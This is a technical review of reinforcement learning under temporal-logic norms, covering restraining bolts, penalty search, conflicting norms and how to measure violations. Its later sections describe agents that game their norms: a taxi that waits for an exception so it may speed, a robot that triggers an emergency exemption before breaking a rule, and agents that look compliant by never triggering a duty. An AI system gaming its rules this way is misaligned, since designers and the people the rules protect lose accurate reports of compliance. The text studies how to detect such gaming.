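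The tests used a simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid, with rules against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The rules concern only the current step and its circumstances, so the system has no automaton. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the agents earned a reward of 77 in the basic version, where the maximum without a violation was 79. In another version, waiting without a passenger was not penalized, and the agents waited until evening, when an exception allows a taxi with a late passenger to speed. On a map with a shortcut across one tile of pavement, an agent with a margin of 1 took the shortcut, committing one violation and earning more than the strict agent.

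With this alternative to penalties, the designer never has to convert violations into task reward. But the margin applies to each decision, not to the whole run. Suppose the robot visits ten wards with one patient each, so its duty restarts at every door. With a margin of 1, each dirty touch is only one violation worse than the best alternative, so the robot can break the norm ten times. Alcaraz judged the final behaviour from a single run, which is little evidence of how often the method fails.

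### Softened priorities and a search for penalties

Neufeld and colleagues' own answer to the garage problem is to stop computing penalties and search for them. A program picks a set of penalties, trains agents with them, scores the resulting behaviour, and uses the scores to choose the next set. The designer's preferences go into the scoring formula:

ζ = (average reward / highest possible reward) + Σ b^rank(i) · (1 − violations of norm i / most possible violations of norm i)

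Each term is at most 1 before it is multiplied by its coefficient. The lowest-ranked norms have rank 1, and two norms can share a rank. With b = 10, a norm of rank 1 has ten times the weight of the task, and a norm of rank 2 has a hundred times the weight. A result from 1983 shows that, if b is large enough, a weighted sum of this form gives the same solution as the strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues keep b small so that a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one.

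In the car example, if the trip is worth the full task reward and at most one collision can happen, the formula implies that the car leaves the garage when b times the collision risk is less than 1. At b = 10, it would drive with nearly a 10% risk of a collision. Limiting the risk to one in a million would take a b of about a million, and a search that scores agents on a few thousand runs can't distinguish a risk that small from zero. Softening therefore fits frequent, minor violations much better than rare and terrible ones.

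The test was Pac-Man on a 5 × 18 maze with 55 food pellets worth 10 points each, two ghosts that wander at random, and two power pellets. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a while, at 200 points each. Winning earns 500, being caught loses 500, and each step costs 1, so the highest possible score is 1,795. Four norms, in six combinations, governed the game:

- *Vegan* forbids eating ghosts.
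- A permission to eat blue ghosts turns *vegan* into *vegetarian*.
- *Hungry* requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. It conflicts with *vegan* and ranks above it.
- *Stop* is a back-up duty to stand still for one turn after eating a ghost.

Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network form of Q-learning, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a randomised policy directly, in small steps. The networks received 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, and the state of each norm's automaton. The team first found suitable training lengths, up to 20 million steps, and then ran 100 search trials for each combination of norms, with penalties between 50 and 5,000 and b = 10. In each trial, they trained five policies and scored each one over 1,000 games. They then trained 20 new policies with the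 chosen penalties and tested each on 10,000 games, to avoid reporting only lucky results from the search.

| Norms | Algorithm | *Hungry* broken, per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten, per game | Games won | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 (all ghosts) | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 (all ghosts) | 85% | 1,498 |
| *Vegan* | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
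| *Vegan* | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| *Vegetarian* | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| *Vegetarian* | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| *Hungry* | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| *Hungry* | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| *Hungry*, *vegan* | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| *Hungry*, *vegan* | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| *Hungry*, *vegetarian* | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| *Hungry*, *vegetarian* | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
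| *Hungry*, *vegan*, *stop* | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| *Hungry*, *vegan*, *stop* | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan agent's score fell from 1,490 to 869 as it went from eating 3.71 ghosts per game to 0.009. The norm accounts for this drop, and the agent did not otherwise play worse. Eating ghosts had earned it about 742 points per game, but its score fell by only 621, and it won more games than before. The most it could have scored without eating a ghost is 995.

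The vegetarian agents were allowed to eat blue ghosts, but the DQN agent ate 1.90 per game and the PPO agent only 0.73. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the chosen features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart, so it avoided ghosts that it was allowed to eat. A table showing only violations would have made PPO look better.

When *hungry* and *vegan* conflict, the ideal is to eat exactly one ghost, early. PPO came close, with 1.03 ghosts per game and *hungry* broken in 4% of games. DQN broke *hungry* in 41% of games and ate a ghost in about 9%, with hardly any overlap, so in about half of its games it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. Those games count as compliant because they ended before the 100-point deadline, but DQN played poorly, scoring only 44 on average.

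The conflict may not have caused DQN's failure. Neufeld and colleagues had tuned these penalties on PPO, and DQN did much better after they added *stop* and searched for new penalties for that set. The back-up duty was also the easiest to learn. DQN never broke it, and PPO broke it about three times in 1,000 games.

The search looks noisy. For *hungry* with *vegetarian*, Neufeld and colleagues also tested an alternative set of penalties. With DQN, it reduced violations of *hungry* from 0.17 to 0.08 per game and of *vegetarian* from 0.21 to 0.05, and lowered the score by 41 points. By the study's own formula, the alternative was clearly better.

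They examined the effect of b on the same two norms. Raising b, which moves towards strict priority, only slightly improved compliance with *hungry*, the higher norm, and markedly increased violations of *vegetarian*. The game score also rose because the agent ate more ghosts. These results support their case that softening the priority somewhat gives better behaviour overall. However, for the other values of b they rescored the trials already run for b = 10 instead of running new searches, so those trials may not include the best penalties for a much larger b.

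The scoring formula is also a weighted sum, so it gives violations a fixed weight. With b = 10 and at most four ghosts per game, eating one ghost lowers a vegan agent's result in the formula as much as losing 4,488 points of score. The search nevertheless chose a training penalty of 1,637 for that norm. The search is mainly useful for finding penalties with which the network learns well, and the formula's own weights may not have that effect. On the merchant's map, the search found different penalties from the exact method but led to the same policy.

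The search also takes a lot of compute. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one core, so 100 trials of five policies can take 2,500 core-hours for a single set of norms. Unlike the exact calculation, though, the search does not need sharply more compute as the number of states grows.

### Images and rival methods

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game, but still took the automaton states from exact labels. The vegan agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game. The vegetarian agents ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, about twice as many as the agents trained on features, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. With the *hungry* norm alone, agents broke it in 14% of games and won only 65%, although the best trial matched the agents trained on features.

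Training on images produced no policies worth reporting for the other combinations. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for missing the *hungry* deadline comes long after Pac-Man could have eaten one. An image network has to learn to connect the missed chance with the later penalty while it is still learning to recognize what is in the images. Neufeld and colleagues propose adapting reward shaping to this problem, but have not tried it yet. The failures matter in practice because simpler methods are least suited to conflicting and delayed duties.

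They compared their agents with two competing methods that also use neural networks. Adam and Eiter's policy fixes use planning to correct an agent's decisions, and OFTEN-DEEPRL builds such corrections into training.

| Method | *Vegan*: ghosts eaten | *Vegan*: score | *Vegetarian*: forbidden ghosts eaten | *Vegetarian*: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
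| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolts clearly perform better on *vegan*. On *vegetarian*, OFTEN-DEEPRL beats DQN on violations and PPO on score, so neither approach is clearly better. The competing methods' figures come from the OFTEN-DEEPRL paper rather than new runs, and the agents with bolts trained on more game steps. Unlike the bolts, the competing methods also need a hand-written abstract model of the game.

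The comparison covers only the two simplest sets of norms because the competing methods can handle only maintenance duties. Nobody has yet tested another deep-learning method on the conflict between *hungry* and *vegan*, so PPO's good result there can be compared only with DQN's poor one.

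## When the norms cannot all be kept

In Pac-Man, *hungry* and *vegan* contradict each other in every game that reaches 100 points. Chance can also stop an agent from keeping all its norms, as when the ward's dispenser turns out to be broken. So can the layout of the world, as on the merchant's map, where every route to the market crosses a dangerous area.

| | Contradiction | Chance | Layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
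| Ward example | a patient falls at night, and the robot must both call out at once and stay silent | the dispenser is broken | the only way to the bed leads through a room that robots must not enter |
| What a designer needs to detect it | the formulas | the formulas and the probabilities of the world | the formulas and a map |
| Probability of keeping every norm | zero once the fall has happened | between zero and one | zero |
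| Remedy outside the agent | rank the norms or write an exception | install a second dispenser | open another way to the bed |

A program can detect a contradiction before training starts by compiling the two compliance formulas together with F(fall ∧ night). If the resulting automaton can't reach a final state, the norms contradict each other whenever a patient falls at night. Without the third formula, the program would miss the contradiction, because a trace in which nobody falls at night satisfies both "call out" and "stay silent".

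### Why the probability of full compliance is a poor guide

One way to train an agent under several norms is to join them into a single formula Φ and look for the policy π with the highest probability of satisfying it, Pr(π ⊨ Φ). *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from temporal-logic specifications, defines the optimal policy this way. But as Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) point out in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, if the highest achievable probability is zero, every policy is optimal under this definition.

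They use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose norm is that all rooms must always be clean. At each step, there is a 20% chance that a person makes a mess. The probability of 50 steps without a mess is 0.8⁵⁰, about one in 70,000. Over an endless run it is zero whatever the robot does, so never leaving the dock is as optimal as cleaning all day.

A tie can also arise partway through a run. Suppose the ward robot has a second norm, to treat the patient before its shift ends, and there is a 50% chance that the dispenser is broken for the whole shift. The best policy keeps both norms with probability 0.5, so at the start some policies are better than others. Once the robot finds the dispenser broken, it cannot keep both norms whatever it does next. Treating the patient with a dirty gripper, leaving the ward and pressing the dispenser's lever all night are then equally good by this measure.

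When an agent maximises the probability of full compliance, a single unavoidable violation makes every policy optimal, because none can comply fully. This resembles what logicians call normative explosion, where a conflict between two duties in standard logics of obligation implies that everything is obligatory.

The normative restraining bolt avoids the tie by counting violations, so a run with one violation ranks above a run with ten. But when some violation is unavoidable, the size of the penalty determines which norm the agent violates, or whether it abandons its task.

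### A dispenser that may be broken

In the ward robot example, with its single hygiene norm and penalty weight w, suppose the dispenser works with probability p and otherwise stays broken for the whole episode. The robot can find out whether the dispenser works only by trying to clean, and its state records a failed attempt.

Going straight to the bed is worth 0.9 · (10 − w). If the robot tries the dispenser first and then treats the patient either way, the touch is its fourth action, and it incurs the penalty only if the dispenser was broken. That is worth

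7.29 − 0.729 · (1 − p) · w

Trying the dispenser first is therefore better if

w > 1.71 / (0.9 − 0.729 · (1 − p))

If the dispenser always works, the threshold is 1.9, as before. It rises to 3.2 if the dispenser works half the time and 7.0 if it works one time in ten. The robot loses as much reward by taking the detour as before, but the detour prevents a dirty touch less often, so the penalty has to be larger to make it worthwhile. The weight of 2 was enough for a working dispenser but would not make the robot try one that works half the time.

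After a failed attempt, the robot can go to the bed and touch the patient, which is worth 0.9 · (10 − w), or give up, which is worth nothing. It treats the patient if w is below 10 and never does if w is above 10. For p = 0.5, the penalty weight gives three different behaviours:

| Penalty weight | Behaviour | Runs with a dirty touch | Patients treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 3.2 | goes straight to the bed | 100% | 100% |
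| 3.2 to 10 | tries the dispenser, then treats the patient either way | 50% | 100% |
| above 10 | tries the dispenser and gives up if it is broken | 0% | 50% |

The penalty thus determines whether patients are treated when the dispenser breaks. A designer who sets w to 50 to be on the safe side has chosen to leave them untreated, while one who sets it to 5 has chosen to have them treated with a dirty gripper, perhaps without ever thinking about a broken dispenser. The outcome also depends on the reward for the task. If treating an urgent patient earns 100, a robot with a weight of 50 treats that patient with a dirty gripper but leaves ordinary patients untreated. This is sensible if the rewards reflect how badly each patient needs treatment, but not if they reflect what the hospital can charge.

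A limit on expected violations gives an odder result. If the hospital allows 0.1 dirty touches per run and the dispenser works half the time, the best policy always tries the dispenser and uses the whole allowance on runs where it is broken. In those runs the robot treats one patient in five, chosen at random.

Strict priority makes the decision explicit, but the designer has to write the duty to treat as a norm. Under the ordered restraining bolt of Neufeld and colleagues, a robot that earns only a task reward for treating the patient never treats anybody when the dispenser is broken. If the designer adds the norm "treat the patient before the shift ends" and ranks it above hygiene, the robot tries the dispenser first, whatever p is, and resorts to a dirty touch if the dispenser fails. However, the bolt discounts later violations, so the robot would keep the patient waiting until the last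 moment of the shift. Counting violations without discounting removes the reason to wait.

Often the right response to a broken dispenser is to call a nurse instead. Suppose a call ends the episode and earns a reward of 4. After a failed attempt, the robot calls if 4 is more than 0.9 · (10 − w), which means w is above 5.6. But if the dispenser works only one time in ten and the penalty is high, trying it first is worth 3.6, less than the 4 for calling immediately, so the robot calls from the door and never tries to clean. The designer can prevent this with a reward machine that gives the reward of 4 only for a call made after a failed attempt.

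### Suspending a norm for one step

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent temporarily suspend a norm in exchange for a penalty. Each norm is an LTL formula with a weight w, and a program compiles the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the automaton reads that step's labels as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton skips the step and stays in its current state, and the agent incurs a penalty of w.

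The violation cost of a run adds up these costs with a discount factor γ:

violation cost = Σ γᵗ · (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

In the ward, the robot can make a dirty run acceptable to the automaton by suspending the norm either when it touches a patient or when it enters. If it suspends the norm at entry, the automaton does not register the entry, no duty arises, and the robot can touch any number of patients with a dirty gripper. For three dirty touches, suspending the norm at each touch incurs a penalty of nearly 3w, while suspending it at entry incurs w. The planner chooses the smallest penalty, so a visit with three dirty touches is penalized no more than a visit with one, apart from discounting. Penalizing each suspended step suits norms such as "stay in the right lane", where every step in the wrong lane needs its own suspension, but it understates repeated breaches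 of a duty that a single event triggers. If a label records whether the gripper is clean, the designer can write the norm as G(touched → gripper clean), so that each dirty touch adds a penalty of w.

The planning procedure has four stages:

1. Build the product of the world and all the automata. An action in this product consists of an ordinary action and a choice of keep or suspend for each norm.
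2. Find the regions of the product in which the agent can stay for ever, moving from any state to any other, while satisfying the acceptance conditions of the automata.
3. For each state in these regions, compute the lowest expected violation cost. The program does this by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's cost from the costs of the states that can follow it.
4. Do the same for all other states, and exclude actions that don't lead to one of the regions.

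The behaviour with the lowest penalty within a region may never visit a state that an automaton has to visit again and again. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore make the agent take a random action with a small probability. In their tests, they could always solve the problem more simply by keeping only the actions with the lowest penalty and searching for suitable regions among those.

After each step of a run, the agent reconsiders all its past choices to keep or suspend, because a choice that seemed to carry the lowest penalty before a chance event may seem to carry a high one afterwards. Dynamic programming stores the lowest penalty for reaching each possible automaton state, so the agent doesn't have to work through its whole history every time.

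Suspending a norm can excuse a violation at a particular step, but it doesn't help when the norm requires an event that can't happen and sets no deadline for it. Suppose the norm is F reported, "eventually report", and a locked door makes reporting impossible. The automaton stays in its start state until it reads the label *reported*, and suspending the norm only keeps it there. It never accepts, so the product contains no suitable region and the method gives no answer. A duty with a deadline avoids this problem because the agent can suspend the norm when the deadline arrives.

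### The vacuum robot's four scenarios

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on the vacuum cleaner in a simulated house with two rooms. Vacuuming drains the battery, and some messes damage the robot. The person moves to the other room with a probability of 0.125 per step. The robot has up to four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
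| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

With γ at 0.99, suspending the cleaning norm for ever costs 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

In the "business as usual" scenario, only the cleaning norm applies. The robot can't keep it, because the person keeps making messes and the battery needs recharging. It vacuums for as long as it can and then docks, since suspending the norm briefly to recharge avoids having to suspend it permanently later.

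Vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates within three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans that up.

Broken glass on the floor damages the robot if the robot vacuums it up, and injures the person each time they walk in. Leaving the glass for a single step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot vacuums despite the damage.

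In the phone call example, the glass is there again, but the robot can now warn the person, who may be on the phone. The robot reaches them in one step, and the probability that they are still talking by then is 0.8. Interrupting them and then leaving the glass there for ever gives an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100 = 103.96. The penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

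The last outcome depends on the discount factor as much as on the norms. With γ at 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass for ever is 200 instead of 100, the total rises to about 204, and the robot vacuums. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. They considered using the average penalty per step instead, but then temporary violations would not count at all.

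The weights also determine how much of one norm violation the robot will accept to avoid another. If it could not warn anybody, it would leave the glass whenever the discounted expected number of injuries was below 0.0025, because 100 + 0.0025 × 40,000 equals the 200 for vacuuming. Someone reviewing the weights can work out that the robot accepts one injury in 400 such cases to spare itself damage, and object. The four scenarios show that the planner balances the weights correctly, but Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves, so the sensible outcomes are little evidence of how easily others could find good ones.

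The method requires a complete model of the world, including every transition probability, which a learning agent normally lacks. Its time and memory requirements also grow exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms multiply the number of actions by 16, and ten would multiply it by 1,024. The number of states grows as well. Neufeld and colleagues add that the method doesn't address back-up duties or permissions.

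### Other ways to measure the least bad run

Planning researchers had already worked on similar problems for robots in deterministic environments. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), a run earns a reward for each formula it satisfies, and the planner looks for the run with the highest total. With ten formulas, trying every subset would take 1,024 searches, but the paper's algorithm needs only one. The rewards are all-or-nothing, so the size of a violation makes no difference. A car that must leave the right lane to pass a parked van loses the reward for "always stay in the right lane" and earns nothing from that formula by moving back.

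Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) studied the same kind of problem in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) extended this work to continuous movement in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*. They measure a violation by what would have to be erased from the run for the rest to obey the rule. Each erased stretch counts in proportion to its duration and the rule's weight, so returning to the lane sooner now reduces the car's violation. The planner adds up violations within each priority class of rules and applies strict priority between classes. Among the least-violating routes that reach the destination, it picks the fastest.

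Requiring the car to reach its destination avoids the garage problem, because the car can't stay at home. It also assumes that reaching the destination is always worth a violation. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) similarly separates a mission that the robot must complete from soft formulas, possibly conflicting, that it satisfies as well as it can. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives a general definition with both priority classes and weights, on the grounds that no system can guarantee every rule under all conditions.

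Erasing steps, like suspending a norm, can't supply an event that never happened. In *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015) let the planner substitute labels in the robot's trace, at a penalty. The planner scores each trace by the lowest total penalty for substitutions that would make it satisfy the formula. In their example, a robot must not step on a carpet until it has reached a pair of slippers, but the slippers lie beyond a carpet. The user sets the penalty at 1 for a carpet violation and 10 for missing the slippers. The robot crosses the carpet, because that incurs a penalty of 1, while staying put incurs 10 for substituting the slippers label into the trace.

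When several labels are wrong at once, the user can choose to add up their penalties or count only the largest. Adding them suits independent tasks, while counting only the largest suits tasks that depend on each other, where missing several is no worse than missing the most important one.

Lahijanian and colleagues tested this on a simulated car-like robot that had to visit five regions of an office in order. Closed doors blocked the first two regions, and skipping them carried penalties of 1 and 3. The robot visited the other three, for a total penalty of 4. In another test, the robot started without information about the doors and replanned each time it found one closed. The penalty of its plan rose from 0 to 1 and then to 4, and it still visited every region it could reach. Planning took 23 seconds in total on average, compared with 4 when the robot had the door information from the start.

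*Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) presents a planning method for tasks that a robot can finish in finite time, but where chance affects whether it can complete them. An example is checking every office in a building where some doors may be closed. The policy first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises the progress made if completion becomes impossible, and last minimises the time or other resources used. The order matters because a robot that put saving resources first would make the task impossible as quickly as it could, since it could then stop.

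Progress is the reduction in the distance to the automaton's final state. The distance is 0 in a final state. In any other state from which the automaton can still reach one, it is

d(q) = min over next states q′ of ( d(q′) + 1 / number of label sets that lead from q to q′ )

This requires no weights from the designer, but it can rank runs strangely. If the task is to check ten offices in any order, the formula gives a distance of 1 at the start, 0.5 after one office, 0.25 after two, and so on, so the first office is worth as much as the other nine together. If one office is closed and the task can't succeed, the robot prefers checking one office for certain to an even chance of checking all nine open offices.

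Prohibitions cause a more serious problem. Suppose the robot with the slippers finds the only path without a carpet blocked. Once the robot steps on the carpet, the automaton can never reach its final state, so reaching the slippers afterwards counts as no progress. Since no action improves the probability or the progress, the robot stays where it is to save time. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2016) criticise the measure for this reason in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* and argue that it suits only tasks such as visiting a set of places in any order.

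Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's method extends substitution costs to environments with random outcomes. In one example, a household robot must carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them and without passing through the bedroom. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.6, because an object partly blocks the kitchen door. The route through the bedroom always succeeds, at a substitution cost of 1. Under Lacerda and colleagues' ordering, the robot would take the direct route, since only that route can satisfy the original instruction, and it would break the dishes 40% of the time. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska compute all the best trade-offs between probability and cost and leave the choice to the user. If the user wants a success rate of 80%, the robot goes through the bedroom half the time, at an average cost of 0.5.

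### One delivery, three answers

A small case shows how much the choice of measure matters. A hospital robot must deliver medicine before a deadline, a norm with a weight of 20. It must also stay out of the isolation room (weight 5) and the quiet zone (weight 1). It has three possible routes:

- The quiet zone takes ten steps to cross and always gets the robot there in time.
- The isolation room takes one step to cross and also gets it there in time.
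- The main corridor breaks no norm, but its door is open only 60% of the time. If the door is closed, the robot misses the deadline.

| Route | Probability of keeping every norm | Expected weight of norms broken | Expected weight, counted per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet zone | 0 | **1** | 10 |
| Isolation room | 0 | 5 | **5** |
| Main corridor | **0.6** | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

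The best entry in each column is in bold, and each column has a different best route. A robot that maximises the probability of full compliance takes the corridor, and would do so even if the door were open only one day in a thousand. If we count each broken norm once, as Tůmová and colleagues do with their rewards, the best route is through the quiet zone. If we count every step, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do, the best route is through the isolation room, and discounting at 0.99 would not change this.

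The middle column gives a sensible result for the isolation room, and the last column does so for the quiet zone. Entering an isolation room spreads germs however short the visit is, whereas noise disturbs patients for as long as it lasts. A designer can use a separate reward machine for each norm, so that one outputs a penalty when the robot enters the isolation room and another outputs a smaller penalty for every step in the quiet zone.

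### Learning to break the right norm

All the methods from Tůmová to Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska plan with a model of the world. For norms with deadlines, a learner can do much the same without one. For a maintenance duty, the restraining bolt's reset after a violation has the same effect as suspending the norm for that step. The bolt always penalizes the step of the violation, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by suspending the trigger. But the learner loses Kasenberg and Scheutz's treatment of norms without an end, which relies on finding the regions where the agent can stay forever.

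Much of the recent research on norms that can't all be kept still concerns planning. *Minimum-Violation Temporal Logic Planning for Heterogeneous Robots under Robot Skill Failures* (2024) deals with teams in which robots lose some of their skills, another case in which chance prevents a specification from being met. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, also cites work on reinforcement learning with soft temporal-logic constraints, which uses limit-deterministic automata. The main recent results on contradictory norms for learning agents are the merchant and Pac-Man tests of Neufeld and colleagues.

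A planner computes the best action for every state, however rarely the agent reaches it, but a learner has to experience a state to learn what to do there. If the dispenser breaks in one run out of 1,000, then 20,000 training episodes include only about 20 runs with a broken dispenser, and the robot's choice in those runs may reflect little more than the starting values in its table. Counterfactual experience doesn't help, because it replays steps from other machine states and not from other states of the world. The designer can start some training episodes with the dispenser already broken, but the robot must not be able to tell these episodes from the others before it tries to clean, and their share must stay small. If the dispenser is broken in half of the training episodes, the robot learns as if p were 0.5, and with a penalty weight of 2 it would stop trying a dispenser that nearly always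 works.

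## Testing the trained agent and the labels it relies on

To test a trained agent, the designer turns off learning, attaches each norm's automaton as a monitor and runs the policy for many episodes. The monitor reads the labels at every step and records violations without changing any reward. Each automaton should reset after a violation so that the monitor counts every dirty touch, not only the first.

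### Counting by duty

For each duty, the monitor records the trigger and whether the agent fulfilled the duty, violated it, or left it open at the end of the episode. The violation rate is the number of violated duties divided by the number triggered.

Dividing the number of violations by the number of episodes can hide a bad result. Suppose a robot must report injuries, and an injury happens in 50 of 10,000 test episodes. If the robot reports only half of them, it breaks the norm in 0.25% of episodes but after 50% of injuries.

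The rate per duty can mislead too. A ward robot could enter and clean nine times, then enter a tenth time and touch its only patient without cleaning. It would have violated 10% of its duties but failed 100% of its patients. The designer should also report violations per patient, or per the equivalent unit in other tasks.

The same test should include an agent trained without norms, using the same network, training length and test episodes. Its violations show how strongly the task encourages breaking the norm. In Pac-Man, agents without norms ate more than three ghosts per game, so the vegan agents' near-zero count must come from the norm. If the agents without norms had also eaten none, the test would not have shown whether the norm training worked.

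### Empty compliance

An agent can also avoid violations by never getting into a situation where the norm requires anything. Suppose that ward episodes begin in the corridor and that the robot may stay there. Four imaginary agents could produce these counts over 1,000 episodes:

| Agent | Duties triggered | Fulfilled | Violated | Still open at the end | Patients treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
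| Trained without norms | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cleans, with rare lapses | 1,000 | 995 | 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stays in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters and idles by the bed | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Counting violations alone ranks the last two agents best, although neither treats anybody. The trigger count shows the failure of the robot in the corridor, and the open duties show the failure of the one by the bed. Task reward would show both failures, so it belongs beside the violations in any report.

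An agent may trigger a norm less often because it is behaving as its designer wanted. The merchant that goes around a dangerous area, for example, never triggers its duty to give up its goods when attacked. If an agent triggers a norm less often than the agent without norms, that is a reason to look at what it does instead.

Alcaraz studies a related problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as other agents game a reward. One example is his taxi that waited until evening, when an exception allowed speeding. His test cases vary three things: whether the agent or something outside it causes the situation that suspends the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that would lead it to suspend the norm anyway. The third matters for judging the agent fairly, because an agent may suspend a norm as a side effect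 of legitimate work.

In the ward, a robot with an emergency exception might learn to press the alarm before each dirty touch, which would keep its violation count at zero. The designer can catch this by counting how often each exception applies, separately counting the cases that the robot caused, and comparing both counts with those of the agent without norms.

### Avoidable and unavoidable violations

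Some violations happen because no compliant action is left. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints (2023)* describes a supervisor for Pac-Man that picks an action complying with the norms, or the least bad action if none complies. A log of which case arose at each step would help separate unavoidable violations from avoidable ones, but it would count too many as unavoidable, because Pac-Man's earlier moves may have put him in a corner where every move breaks a norm. For this reason, one of the paper's norms forbids him to stop where a ghost could run into him on the next step and be eaten.

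It is fairer to judge the robot from the moment a duty is triggered. In a simulator, the designer can record facts that the robot cannot see, such as whether the dispenser works. Suppose 1,000 duties arise and the robot violates 130 of them, including all 100 that arise when the dispenser is broken. The robot violates 30 of the other 900 duties, so its avoidable violation rate is 3.3%.

Whether the 100 violations were unavoidable depends on the robot's other duties, since it could always have avoided them by leaving the patient untreated. Violations can be divided into avoidable and unavoidable only after the designer has specified which duties rank above hygiene, and the report should include that ranking next to the figures.

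### What zero violations prove

Suppose the robot breaks the norm in none of 1,000 triggered duties. If its true violation rate is p and the duties are independent, the probability of such a clean test is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a robot violates the norm with probability p on each duty, independently of the others, its chance of completing 1,000 duties without a violation is (1 − p)^1000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. Any higher rate would produce at least one violation in more than 95% of such tests, so a test with no violations gives an upper 95% bound of about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, zero violations in n duties give a bound of about 3/n. A robot that breaks the norm on average once in 1,000 duties would still pass the test 37% of the time. One violation in 1,000 duties raises the bound to about 0.47%.

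Under the rule, the hospital that needed a failure rate of one shift in 100,000 would have to run about 300,000 test shifts without a failure, which is possible in a simulator but hardly on a ward. If the trigger is rare, the designer can start test episodes just before it, provided that the starting states resemble those the agent reaches on its own.

The bound holds only under the conditions of the test. If all 1,000 duties come from ten long episodes, they are not independent, and the real bound is looser. The bound also applies to one finished policy, not to the training method. If a designer trains 20 policies, as Neufeld and colleagues did for their final Pac-Man figures, and all 20 turn out well, up to 14% of future training runs could still produce bad policies.

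### Model checking

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a model checker can calculate the violation rate without any sampling. A finished policy π fixes the action in every pair of world state and automaton state, so only chance is left in the product. Let x be the probability of an eventual violation from a given pair. It is 1 once the violation has happened and 0 wherever the policy can no longer reach one. For every other pair,

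x(⟨s, u⟩) = Σ p(s′ | s, π(⟨s, u⟩)) · x(⟨s′, u′⟩)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and u′ is the automaton state that follows. The equations are linear, with one unknown per pair.

Take the ward robot with a penalty weight of 2.3, which goes to the dispenser from the door but touches the patient at once if it finds itself at the bed with its duty pending. Suppose that at the door and at the dispenser, a nurse wheels it to the bed with probability 0.01 before it can act. Then

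x(bed, duty pending) = 1

x(dispenser, duty pending) = 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0 = 0.01

x(door, duty pending) = 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0199

So the robot breaks the norm in about 2% of runs. A test of 100 episodes would miss this 13% of the time.

The same program can find the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve while still treating the patient. Here that minimum is zero, because the robot could go back to the dispenser, so the whole 2% is avoidable. To detect empty compliance, the program can also calculate the exact probabilities that the policy triggers the duty and that it finishes the task.

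Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can handle millions of states, enough for a robot with 1,000 positions and ten independent duties. They cannot list the states of a world that the agent sees through a camera. Their results also depend on the accuracy of the model's probabilities. If the designer estimated these from 1,000 recorded steps in which no nurse intervened, the model leaves out interventions and the calculated violation rate is zero, although the data are compatible with an intervention in 0.3% of steps.

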